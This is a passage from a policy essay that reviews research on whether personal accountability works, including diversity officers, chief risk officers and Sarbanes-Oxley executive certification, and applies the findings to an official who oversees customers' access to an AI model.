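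What the official has to answer for also matters. She can be accountable for the outcome, as in the invented example where she loses $2 million if someone detects a breach, or for the process, as when she has to explain how she decided which accounts to close. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, describes pure process accountability as judging people on their efforts, with minimal regard for the results.

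Psychologists long thought that process accountability, which asks people to justify how they reached a decision, was better than outcome accountability. Judging people by outcomes tends to have harmful side effects, while asking them to justify their reasoning improves many kinds of judgment. Process accountability also suits work where disasters are rare. In the invented example, an official who takes no care still gets through 96% of years without a breach, so a year without one is weak evidence that she does her job well.

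But de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that this benefit depends on the task. In three studies, people combined several clues to make a judgment. Process accountability consistently helped when the task was simple and each clue counted separately. It gave no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on the others, because it improved step-by-step analysis and the harder tasks required a different kind of thinking.

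An official who oversees an AI model makes both simple and difficult decisions. Deciding whether a chemist who has moved to another project still needs access is fairly simple, and having to explain the decision will probably improve it. Deciding whether a series of chemistry questions is suspicious is harder, because the same question may be harmless from one user and alarming from another, or alarming only in light of the user's earlier questions. Having to explain her reasoning may not make the official any better at noticing the difference.

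Process accountability can also turn into the paperwork that sceptics expect, if the people judging it only check that the head of research security followed the steps. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2017) reviewed how American policymakers hold schools accountable. They distinguished accountability for following rules from professional accountability, and recommended more use of the second. For the head of research security, that would mean answering to people who do similar work and can tell whether a well-written memo reflects a real review.

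Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people made one-off judgments for a researcher. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* instead studied a real workplace, where 3,266 managers at one company rated 17,149 employees. Making the managers more accountable did not detectably narrow the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. The sample was probably large enough to detect an effect, and inattentive managers probably don't explain the result. Biased ratings are a different problem from unsafe use of AI, but the result suggests that methods that work in the laboratory may not work on busy managers.

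### Giving someone the job

Appointing an official puts pressure on that person's conscience, and it also gives the organization someone whose job includes dealing with the problem. The best evidence on the second effect comes from American employers who wanted more women and black people in management.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. The researchers tracked who became a manager, typically over 25 years, using the annual reports that larger employers must give the US government on the race and sex of their staff. They also interviewed someone at each workplace, usually a personnel manager, about which diversity programs it had used and when each began.

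The researchers compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program, adjusting for changes that affected all employers in a given year. This removes the effect of fixed differences between employers, such as one company having always been keener than others on promoting women.

Some of the programs gave a person or group responsibility for progress. Others tried to change managers' behaviour by training them or rating their record on diversity. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each demographic group changed after an employer adopted each program.

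| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan, with goals and usually a responsible officer | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

These are changes in odds, and the changes in percentage points were smaller. At the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were white women rose from 23% to about 26%, and the share who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

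Assigning responsibility also seemed to make other programs work better. Training, for example, did more for white women at workplaces that had made someone responsible. Kalev and colleagues explained this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that executives with a specialized goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. Otherwise, managers under pressure to meet production and financial targets neglect the new goal.

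The result may not be causal, because employers chose which programs to adopt. Suppose a new chief executive wants more women in management. She might appoint a diversity manager and also tell every department head to promote more women. The share of women in management would then rise even if the diversity manager had no effect. Comparing the company before and after the appointment doesn't solve this, because the company's attitude changed too.

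Kalev and colleagues tried to rule this out. They looked for signs that something else had begun to change two or three years before each program started, and they repeated the analysis using only employers that adopted the program at some point. The results were much the same. Because interviewees might have misremembered old dates, they also ran the analysis without data from before 1990, and the pattern held. These checks make the finding more credible, but none would detect a new chief executive who made all the changes at once.

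Even if the effect is real, it is weaker evidence for naming an official than it first appears. The committees did at least as well as the full-time staff for women, and about as well for black men. The UK banking commission had complained that committees let individuals escape responsibility, but these committees apparently worked. The benefit may have come from making anyone responsible for the problem, whether a person or a committee. The staff were also full-time specialists, whereas an organization that buys AI can give the title of lead to someone who already has a demanding job.

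The findings on federal contractors are closer to an AI developer's situation because an outsider, the US government, imposed the duty. It required contractors to make a staff member responsible for affirmative action and to give that person authority, resources and access to top management, which is more than OpenAI's addendum gives its lead. Yet employers that became contractors saw no direct increase in the diversity of their managers. This was true even when the researchers left the diversity programs out of the analysis, so that any benefit from the programs would have been attributed to becoming a contractor.

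Government compliance reviews raised the odds by about 8% for both white women and black men. Lawsuits helped all three groups.

Contractor status seemed to help indirectly, since diversity training worked better at contractors than elsewhere. Some employers may also have improved their numbers before bidding for government work, which would hide part of the effect. Enforcement was also imperfect, since 7% of the contractors never wrote an affirmative action plan. Still, more change followed when employers chose to give someone the job than when an outside rule required them to, unless inspectors also came to check. This fits the view that naming a responsible person needs to be combined with other measures.

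This evidence is also hard to apply to safety because success can be harder to measure. A diversity manager and her boss can count the women in management each year to see whether she is succeeding. A head of research security can't count the misuse that didn't happen, but she can count the accounts that nobody needs any more. The diversity evidence is most relevant to routine controls of that sort.

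### Data protection officers and chief risk officers

European data protection law requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), one of the closest legal parallels to an AI customer's safety lead. *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, drew on a survey with 3,625 respondents and concluded that the role often pays for itself, particularly at companies with a positive attitude to compliance. But those companies might have done well without an officer. The study also looked at financial benefits, so it doesn't show whether an officer makes a company handle personal data more carefully.

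The evidence on banks is better, and less favourable to naming an official. Around 2000, regulators introduced policies to control how much risk banks took, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, with Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, 2017) found that banks' holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then rose sharply. According to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the study covered the 157 largest US banks, and those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest of the new products.

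The researchers suggested two reasons. One was that the risk officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given amount of risk. Pernell said in a release from the American Sociological Association that the officers came to see the banks' safety cushions as money that wasn't serving shareholders. They favoured using derivatives to take risk up to the permitted limit. The second reason was that other managers may have become less careful once the bank had somebody to worry about risk for them.

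Banks also chose whether to appoint a risk officer, and a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had good reason to hire someone who understood them. So the appointments may have been a sign of growing risk rather than its cause. But if the researchers are right, authority and expertise are not enough to make an official improve safety, because she may use both for other goals. A drug company could easily repeat the mistake by choosing as its accountable official the head of AI-driven discovery, who knows the model better than anyone but whose bonus depends on how much the chemists use it.

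## Whether personal certification changed financial reporting

A chief executive can fire the finance chief, order an investigation or hold back a report she distrusts. The certifications that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced in 2002 are therefore a good way to study what a personal signature adds when the signer already has power.

### What the executives sign

The Section 302 certificate goes into every annual and quarterly report. Executives certify the report only to the extent of their knowledge, as in the certificate the SEC proposed in June 2002. But they also vouch for the company's internal controls, the procedures for catching errors and theft before they distort the accounts, and certify that these controls bring important information to their attention.

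Having to certify controls makes ignorance a weaker excuse. An executive who signs a false report can still say that nobody told her about the problem. But she has also certified that the company had a system for telling her and that she had checked it, so she has to explain why she didn't know.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate stating that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs it knowing it is false faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if she acted wilfully.

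Neither certificate obliges a company to have good controls. Section 302 imposes only duties to disclose, as Coates and Srinivasan (2014) point out in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies of the Act. An executive whose company has bad controls can sign truthfully as long as she has told the audit committee how bad they are.

In a similar certificate, the head of research security would state that she has a working way to find out who uses the AI model, that she tested it last quarter, and that she has told the developer what is wrong with it. OpenAI's biology form requires much less of its signatory.

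### The order that came first

The SEC's order of June 27, 2002, a month before the Act became law, covered 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. It required their chief executives and finance chiefs either to swear that the company's recent reports were accurate or to describe under oath what made that statement untrue. They also had to declare whether they had reviewed their sworn statement with the audit committee. The SEC estimated that complying would take about 25 hours.

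The oath covered reports that companies had already filed. A draft by the SEC listed the company's latest annual report and the reports it had filed since. According to CNN/Money (2002), about 300 of the 947 companies had changed their chief executives and finance chiefs in the past year, so the new ones were swearing to reports filed when they worked elsewhere.

These executives could only recheck reports that had already been prepared and correct any errors they found. A day later, CNN/Money (2002) reported that a handful of companies, including the lender Household International, had restated their results because of the order. This is the most direct evidence from the episode that having to sign led anyone to change anything.

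Most research on the order looked at share prices instead. The order suits this research because it resembles an experiment. The SEC chose companies by revenue, not because it suspected them, and posted each company's certification date on its website. If investors thought they had learned something new from the oath, share prices should have moved.

### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so researchers usually run an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else.

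Suppose the drug company's chief executive certifies its accounts on a Tuesday, and its shares rise 3%. The researcher first looks at several earlier months to see how the shares normally move with the market. Say they tend to rise 1.2% whenever the market rises 1%. If the market rose 2% on that Tuesday, the shares should have risen about 2.4% anyway. The remaining 0.6% is the abnormal return, the part that general market movements do not explain:

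abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The researcher estimates a and b from the earlier months. In this invented example, a is zero and b is 1.2.

An abnormal return of 0.6% at one company means little, because unrelated news, such as a rival's failed drug trial, may easily move its shares that much. The researcher therefore averages the abnormal returns of many companies, each on its own certification day. The effects of unrelated news should mostly cancel out, and the researcher can then test whether the average is larger than chance would produce.

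The effects of unrelated news cancel out less well when many companies certify on the same day, because one piece of news can then move all their stock prices together. This was a problem in 2002, when a large share of the companies waited until the August 14 deadline.

### How investors reacted

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies they counted as having the August deadline. They called certification a "non-event" after finding no significant stock price reaction when companies certified, or just after the deadline at companies that had not certified by then.

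Haslem's explanation, quoted by Yeager in *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". This is plausible, because investors already had reason to worry about the companies that failed to certify, which were either in bankruptcy or had well-publicized accounting problems.

Griffin and his colleague David Lont asked whether share prices moved more than usual in either direction. For 645 of the companies, they compared prices in the summer of 2002 with prices around similar filings from 1995 to 2001. Prices moved more than usual around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act, and the SEC's proposal to extend certification to every listed company. Prices also moved more when companies certified on August 14, but not when companies certified on other days. Griffin and Lont concluded that investors were paying attention but were unsure what certification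 would cost.

The timing weakens this conclusion. The telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud on June 25, two days before the SEC's order. Griffin and Lont adjusted for overall market movements, but the scandal probably hurt companies with doubtful accounts more than others, and that difference would look like a reaction to the order.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) found in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* that shares of companies that certified by the deadline rose more than expected, on average. The gap between the buying and selling prices of these shares also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about dealing with someone better informed. The gains were larger where an oath should have been most reassuring, at companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively, or used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

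Hirtle (2003) studied 40 companies that own banks in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*. Outsiders may find it hard to judge a bank's accounts because much of its value is in loans to borrowers they know little about. Hirtle estimated that certification raised the companies' share prices by 0.85% to 1%.

Hirtle reached that figure by combining two gains. On the days when the banks certified, their average abnormal return was only 20 to 30 basis points, which could have been chance. But on July 31, the two banks that certified first gained more than 2%, and shares in most of the banks that had not yet certified also rose. Hirtle's explanation was that investors saw the first two certify and concluded that the others would too. If so, part of the other banks' gain came before they certified, and the two gains should be counted together.

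| When the bank certified | Abnormal return on its certification day | Including its gain on July 31 |
|---|---|---|
| By August 9 | 80 to 100 basis points | 140 to 200 basis points |
| August 12 or 13 | No clear change | 30 to 70 basis points |
| August 14 | No clear change | 100 to 150 basis points |
| All banks | 20 to 30 basis points, not significant | 85 to 100 basis points |

The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on July 31. If something else lifted these banks that day, most of the effect disappears. Hirtle checked this against the 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, and found no significant gains on the same dates. The smaller banks among those covered did gain, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of the banks also filed their quarterly reports on the day they certified, but those that filed on a different day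 gained at least as much.

### Why the results differ

Bhattacharya and colleagues found no average gain and Griffin and Lont found more volatility, but these results can both be true. If half the companies' shares rise by 1% and the other half fall by 1%, the average abnormal return is zero even though every share moved.

Hirtle's result is also consistent with a finding of no reaction among companies in general. If 40 banks gained 1% and the other 648 companies gained nothing, the average gain across all 688 would be less than 0.06%, which would be almost impossible to detect.

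An event study also measures only how share prices respond to news that investors did not already expect. Suppose a company would be worth 10% more if it certified than if it failed to, and investors are already 95% sure that it will certify. When it does, its shares should rise by only about 0.5%, because most of the difference is already in the price. Almost every company did certify, so a small reaction on the day does not show that investors thought the oath was worthless.

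It is harder to explain why Bhattacharya and colleagues found no average gain when Chang and colleagues found one under the same order. The stock market rallied around the deadline, according to CNN/Money's reports at the time. Companies under investigation may have rebounded more strongly than their earlier share prices would predict, which could look like a reward for certifying. But Griffin and Lont criticized Bhattacharya and colleagues for not allowing for companies' earnings announcements, and for measuring normal volatility over a period that included the certification days, which would make any unusual movement harder to see.

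Coates and Srinivasan judged the evidence from event studies of certification to be mixed, and impossible to reconcile because the studies used different methods. The evidence probably rules out a large gain for the average company, but a small gain is quite possible at companies whose accounts investors distrusted.

### What a share price cannot show

Even a clear result would not settle whether certification changed how executives behaved, because a share price reflects what investors believe a company is worth. Investors could have been relieved to see a chief executive swear to last year's accounts even if she had signed without reading them and changed nothing in them.

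The share price can also stay flat when conduct improves, if investors already expected the improvement or think it costs as much as it is worth. Haslem said the certificates imposed a cost without much benefit.

A company's share price can fall because certification worked as the SEC intended. If a chief executive rereads her company's accounts before swearing to them, finds that they overstate profits, and corrects them, the shares will probably fall.

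Hirtle did find one result more closely related to the accounts themselves. In the year after certification, analysts' forecasts of the certifying banks' profits varied less than before. The accounts may have become easier to understand, or the banks may have been having a calmer year. Hirtle described the evidence as preliminary.

### Whether the accounts became more accurate

Researchers can't directly see most manipulation by executives, so they look in the accounts for signs of earnings management, which means using accounting choices or business decisions to make profits look better or smoother.

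The most common sign comes from accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. If the drug company delivers $10 million of medicine in December and the hospital pays in March, the sale counts towards this year's profit even though the cash arrives next year. Such differences are normal, but many also depend on judgement. For example, the finance chief can raise this year's profit, without any extra sales, by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay.

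Researchers predict how large a company's accruals should be, usually from its change in revenue and the value of its equipment, and compare this with the actual figure:

discretionary accruals = (profit − operating cash flow) − predicted normal accruals

A large remainder suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody used judgement to move profits up or down. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined the financial statements of 12 companies with very large remainders. More than half had taken big write-downs or restructuring charges, and the others had mergers or fast growth in unpaid bills and inventory. Some of these may have been manipulation, but others were probably ordinary events that the formula could not predict.

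#### From accounting choices to business decisions

Cohen and colleagues studied 8,157 companies outside finance from 1987 to 2005. Earnings management through accruals rose steadily for years, was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Most of the fall was in accruals that raised profits, the kind regulators worry about most.

But executives can also manage profits through real business decisions. They can cut advertising and research, or offer discounts in December to bring forward sales from January. They can also make more units than they need, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and makes each one look cheaper to produce. Cohen and colleagues found that these practices became more common after the Act, including at companies that had only just reached an important profit target.

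They suggested that executives had switched to methods that were harder to detect, even though these cost shareholders more. For example, cutting a useful research project does more damage than making an optimistic guess about unpaid bills. But a finance chief who cuts the project to reach a target can report the lower spending accurately and sign the certificate honestly.

The same could easily happen at the drug company. If the head of research security has to certify that only current project members have accounts, a chemist who loses his account may borrow a colleague's login. The logs would then become less useful, even though the certificate would be accurate.

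Later research makes it less certain that companies switched from manipulating accruals to manipulating earnings through business decisions. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, had mixed success replicating the original results. They supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on research design choices. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018, contradicts the switch, finding that manipulation through business decisions also fell after the new rules.

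The same research found that manipulation through accruals fell at first but later returned to its old level. Executives were still signing the certificates when it did, which weakens the case that certification caused the fall. Either signing had become routine, or the early improvement came from something temporary, such as fear after the scandals. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they could not tell from their trends whether the fall was caused by the Act or by the publicity and prosecutions around it.

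#### Studies closer to the certificates

A University of Hawaii dissertation, *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, tried to measure the effect of the SEC's order separately. It found that discretionary accruals changed around the time of certification, especially those that raised profits. But the change was usually not significant after the order, and the result held only for accruals measured from the cash flow statement, not for those measured from changes in the balance sheet.

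The balance-sheet method is the cruder of the two, since a merger can change a company's balance sheet without any manipulation, so this failure does not refute the finding. But it does show that the effect depended on the measure used, whereas the dissertation's finding for the Act as a whole held under both measures. The dissertation also found no consistent evidence that companies that certified late had inflated their profits, which fits Haslem's view that the oath did little to separate good companies from bad ones.

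In *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, Mastrolia (2009) examined quarterly reports from before and after Sections 302 and 906 took effect. Reporting improved at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively but worsened at companies that had managed them very little. Mastrolia suggested that certification might work best at the companies that manage earnings most aggressively.

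Both of Mastrolia's results would be expected even if the certificates had no effect, because accruals vary from year to year, partly by chance, and tend to reverse. Companies with unusually large or small accruals will therefore tend to move closer to the average later. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would need to check whether companies sorted in the same way during the 1990s moved back towards the average by less than Mastrolia's companies did.

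Before the Act, some companies chose to publish a certificate voluntarily. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that these companies were less likely to inflate their profits. But companies with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so their honesty may have led them to certify, rather than the certificate making them honest. This is why Romano thought an optional certificate could give investors more information than a compulsory one. Similarly, a developer may learn something useful from which customers volunteer to name an official, but it gives up this information if it requires every customer to name one.

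#### Restatements

Restatements, in which companies correct their earlier accounts, are another measure of the quality of reporting. According to Cunningham, they peaked at 1,788 in 2006, then fell, but rose again to 479 in 2024. He took their persistence as a sign that the Act had not materially reduced errors.

The number of restatements is hard to interpret, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds a mistake. Coates and Srinivasan attributed most of the early rise to greater vigilance, and found that restatements after the Act tended to involve smaller amounts and were more often due to honest errors. If chief executives check the accounts more carefully because they have to sign every quarter, restatements could well increase for a few years.

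### The Indian comparison of annual and quarterly profits

The American studies mostly compare companies before and after 2002, when much else in financial regulation was also changing. India offers a better comparison, because its Companies Act 2013 made certification compulsory for annual accounts but not for quarterly ones.

*Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?* (Shette and Kuntluru, 2025) examines the reported profits of 4,128 listed companies for the two years before the law and the two years after it, looking for signs that companies had rounded their profits up. A company with a profit of 398 million rupees has a reason to report 401 million instead, because it sounds much better, and doing so changes the second digit from a nine to a zero. If many companies do this, their profits will have too many zeros as the second digit and too few nines.

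To find out how many is too many, Shette and Kuntluru used Benford's Law, a formula for how often each digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers with d as their second digit is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/(10 + d)) + log₁₀(1 + 1/(20 + d)) + … + log₁₀(1 + 1/(90 + d))

This gives about 12.0% for zero and 8.5% for nine. Lower digits are more common because a growing number stays longer on each of them. A profit has to grow by 10% to get from 100 million to 110 million, but only by about 5% to get from 190 million to 200 million.

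Before India required certification of annual results, the shares of zeros and nines in annual profits differed significantly from the expected shares, but afterwards they did not. Quarterly profits showed no such improvement. Shette and Kuntluru concluded that certification had made annual profits more reliable, and recommended that India require it for quarterly results too.

The comparison has an advantage over the American research because the annual and quarterly profits come from the same companies, run by the same executives in the same years. A healthier economy or a general fear of scandal should have improved both. Shette and Kuntluru describe India as having weak enforcement, so the result is some evidence that certificates can work where executives have less reason to expect punishment.

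However, rounding is a crude measure of honesty. It can help detect profits being nudged from 398 million to 401 million, but not the much larger exaggeration of inflating them from 340 million to 370 million. It also can't show which companies cheated, because many honestly reported profits have zero as their second digit. If executives stopped rounding but continued to exaggerate in other ways, the test would still show an improvement.

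The statistics also leave some doubt, because a deviation can be significant before the law and insignificant after it without having changed by a significant amount. Suppose the excess of zeros fell from 1.1 percentage points to 0.9, and the threshold for significance was 1.0. The first result would be significant and the second would not, although the excess had barely changed. A direct test of whether annual profit reporting improved more than quarterly reporting would be more convincing.

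The greatest difficulty is that the Companies Act introduced certificates as part of a rewrite of Indian company law, which also required listed companies to rotate their auditors. Auditors usually examine annual accounts much more thoroughly than quarterly results, so tougher auditing would improve the reporting of annual profits and have little effect on that of quarterly profits. Certification would produce the same pattern.

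India could resolve much of this uncertainty by following the recommendation. If it made executives certify quarterly results without changing how auditors check them, and suspicious rounding then fell, certification would be the most likely cause. For now, the study is the best evidence that certification itself improves accounts, but it supports only modest confidence.

### Separating the signature from Section 404, the auditors and Enron

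Section 404, the most controversial rule introduced alongside the American certification requirement, required managers to assess their companies' financial controls and, at larger companies, an auditor to check them. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. Executives had also seen what an accounting scandal could do to a company when Enron and WorldCom collapsed.

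Coates and Srinivasan concluded that the quality of American accounts seemed to have risen after the Act, but that the evidence on the cause was weak. The Act applied to all large listed companies at once, so researchers had no similar group of American companies to compare them with. Its parts were also designed to support one another. An audit committee that hears about a weakness because of Section 302 may ask the auditor to look into it, and Section 302 and the committee would then both have contributed to the result.

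The timing helps a little to separate the effect of certification from that of Section 404 reports. Executives began signing certificates in August 2002, but larger companies did not have to file the reports until 2004, so any improvement in 2002 and 2003 came before them. During those two years, however, companies were already preparing for the reports, the scandals were still recent, and the SEC received a large budget increase.

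#### Where researchers could isolate Section 404

The evidence is better for Section 404, because the SEC postponed it for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. Companies just above that line are much like those just below it, so differences between their accounts probably come from Section 404. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Peter Iliev that made this comparison for 2004. The companies that had to comply reported significantly lower accruals, which Iliev interpreted as more cautious accounting. Their audit fees rose by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company in the study.

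Executives on both sides of the size threshold had to sign the certificates, so the comparison cannot show whether signing helped. It does show that signing alone left room for improvement, because the accounts became more cautious when an outsider also had to check the controls. The result applies only to small companies near the threshold, and the largest companies may have had better controls to begin with.

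Better auditing also seems to have mattered. About half of the 1,233 small firms that audited listed companies stopped doing so after the Act, and Coates and Srinivasan report that those firms had done lower-quality work. They cite another study in which the share of detected corporate frauds that were uncovered by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. If auditors were catching more fraud, executives had a good reason to behave better whether or not they personally certified the financial reports.

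Rules from 1992 made American banks report on their internal controls, a decade before the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. After the rules took effect, the amounts that banks set aside for bad loans became a better guide to their actual losses. This suggests that control reports can improve accounts without those certificates.

#### Where companies certified without an auditor's check

The reverse case, certification without a Section 404 audit, is rarer. Under European rules from 2006, officers had to certify but auditors did not have to attest to the controls. The Netherlands had a version of Section 302, and companies had to either follow it or explain why they did not. Coates and Srinivasan cite research on 2004 and 2005 that found fewer abnormal accruals at companies that followed the Dutch rule.

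This result favors certification, but Dutch companies could choose whether to sign, and those with cleaner accounts may have been more willing to, as with the voluntary American certificates. The explanations given by companies that did not comply were unrelated to the quality of their accounts, so letting companies explain instead of comply didn't seem to put much pressure on them.

Cunningham, a critic of the auditor's check in Section 404, told Congress that improvements after the Act might instead have come from the certificates and stronger audit committees. He thought these worked better because the people who falsify accounts are typically executives, not auditors. This is a sensible argument about whom a rule should target, but it doesn't measure what the certificates achieved.

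#### When checking makes an executive worse off

Research on Section 404 also shows how personal responsibility and internal checks can work against each other. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study of companies that had to make a major correction to their accounts, which found that only 32.4% had previously reported a serious weakness in their controls. At many of the others, the executives who certified their evaluation of the controls had probably either missed the problem or found it and kept quiet.

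Companies seem to have benefited from not reporting weaknesses. In a follow-up study, companies that had not reported a weakness before their correction were less likely to face lawsuits or SEC penalties, or to lose their managers, than those that had. The researchers' explanation was that managers who had reported nothing could plausibly say they had not known. This resembles the invented example in which an official gains nothing by reading the logs, because her own checks expose every breach. If the head of research security tells the developer that she can't track who uses shared logins, and misuse then occurs through one of them, her warning could become evidence against her.

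Stronger controls on paper may also protect chief executives from being replaced. *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) studied 410 companies that had announced corrections to their accounts between 1997 and 2006, comparing those that had to comply with Section 404 to smaller ones that were exempt. After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely than before to replace their chief executive following a correction, while companies that had to comply became 26% less likely.

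Pozner and colleagues argued that the tougher rules made companies look respectable, so those companies felt less need to show they were dealing with the problem. Exempt companies had no such protection and replaced their chief executives to reassure people. There was no similar difference in replacements of finance chiefs, who control the accounts more directly. This suggests that companies replaced chief executives partly for show.

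Section 404 may also have led companies to find and correct smaller errors, which would have given their boards less reason to fire anyone. But if Pozner and colleagues are right, combining a named official with other measures does not always strengthen accountability, though people who propose such measures tend to assume it does. If a developer inspected the drug company and certified its controls, the company's managers could defend themselves when something went wrong by saying that the developer had approved the arrangements.

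## Whether named executives are punished, and whether that matters

Executives who falsely certify their company's accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can be sent to prison, but American prosecutors have seldom enforced this. In 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, of false certification, a charge that could have brought 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Many lawyers had thought his case ideal for the new law, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Several of HealthSouth's finance executives had already pleaded guilty, and two of its former finance chiefs had admitted breaking the certification rule.

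### Proving what the executive knew

Because Section 906 covers only knowingly false certificates, prosecutors had to show both that HealthSouth's accounts were wrong and that Scrushy knew it. The jury acquitted him on all of the roughly three dozen counts, so the verdict is weak evidence about the certification law in particular.

The Scrushy case shows how little a false-certification charge adds to a fraud charge. Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer, told The New York Sun that it was "just another variation on the basic charge" of fraud. If jurors had decided that Scrushy knew about the fraud, they would almost certainly have convicted him of false certification too. Without proof that he knew, prosecutors could not use the certificate alone to convict him.

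Prosecutors do win when they have that proof. In 2014 a colleague told Brian Block, the finance chief of a property company, that the company had overstated a measure of its first-quarter earnings, reporting 26 cents a share instead of 23. Block told neither the auditors nor the board's audit committee. He and two colleagues then met in his office and put invented figures into a spreadsheet, which hid the error in the next quarterly report, according to *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Block certified that report. *Former American Realty Capital Partners CFO Sentenced for Accounting Fraud* (GlobeSt, 2017) reported that a jury convicted him in 2017 on six counts, two of them for false certification. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

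Convictions for false certification were rare from the start. Between July 2002 and July 2007, at least 63 former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to corporate fraud or lost at trial, but only three of the convictions included false certification, partly because many of the frauds took place before the certificates existed.

It was easier to prove what Block knew because a colleague had warned him. A finance chief whose staff are afraid to bring her bad news is harder to convict, so a law that punishes executives only for what they knew gives her little reason to find out more.

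### Why the SEC seldom acts on a certificate alone

Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, argue that the SEC's rule on Section 302 certificates lets it act against executives for negligence as well as deliberate lies. But they found that the SEC had brought few cases under the rule, and that enforcement against the chiefs of S&P 500 companies was "nearly nonexistent".

*Unflexed Muscle* (2025), their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the research, reports that from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing a chief executive or finance chief of breaking the certification rule. In the 2024 fiscal year, it brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds. In more than 20 years it had never brought a case solely over a negligent certificate, and apparently only one solely over a knowingly false one. It usually added a certification claim to a fraud case, most often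 against executives of small companies. Zito saw the same pattern in the SEC's first five years of certification cases and called the claims "mere piling on".

Companies corrected their accounts 479 times in 2024, by Cunningham's count. Even if every certification action from those five years had come from that year's corrections, about 95% of the corrections would have led to no action. Many corrections fix small, honest mistakes, so the SEC had no reason to pursue them all, and few executives may have deserved a case. Still, an executive who signs carelessly and later has to correct the accounts is very unlikely to face a penalty for the signature.

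Steinberg and Steinberg regard this restraint as a deliberate policy choice, but doubts about the law may also have contributed. In the SEC's case against Angelo Mozilo, the former chief executive of the mortgage lender Countrywide, a federal judge ruled that a false certificate was not in itself a violation, according to the order reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011). But in 2016 a federal appeals court adopted what McLaughlin (2016) called "an expansive view of liability" for chief executives and finance chiefs under the Act. The SEC's low count for 2020 to 2024 came after that ruling, so legal doubt can't be the whole explanation.

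Shareholders have also struggled to use the certificates in court. Some argued that a false certificate was itself evidence that the executive had intended to deceive them. Two appeals courts rejected this argument in 2006 and 2007, according to Zito. One reasoned that otherwise every accounting error at a listed company would count as evidence of fraud. A certificate helps to show intent only if the executive had reason to suspect the accounts, for example because of glaring irregularities.

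In 2023 another appeals court held that Section 302 certificates were statements of opinion. According to BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), the shareholders lost because they had not adequately alleged that the executives either disbelieved what they signed or failed to make a meaningful inquiry. In principle this gives executives a sensible incentive to ask questions, since asking makes them safer, but shareholders seldom know what an executive asked.

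Many companies protect their chief executives by having junior managers sign certificates too, much as Emory University did. Zito found no case in which the SEC treated an inaccurate junior certificate as a violation of Section 302. Senior executives at Tenet Healthcare signed these supporting certificates while, according to the SEC, they exploited a loophole in government payments to hospitals and hid this from investors. The company paid a $10 million penalty without admitting the allegations. If the head of research security asks laboratory heads to sign their lists of users, signing may make them check the lists, but probably only their employer would punish them for signing carelessly.

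### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

Timothy Brown, whose job was much closer to hers, was the chief information security officer of SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a serious breach, known as Sunburst, in 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown, but no other executive. It alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security weaknesses and its response to the breach, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025).

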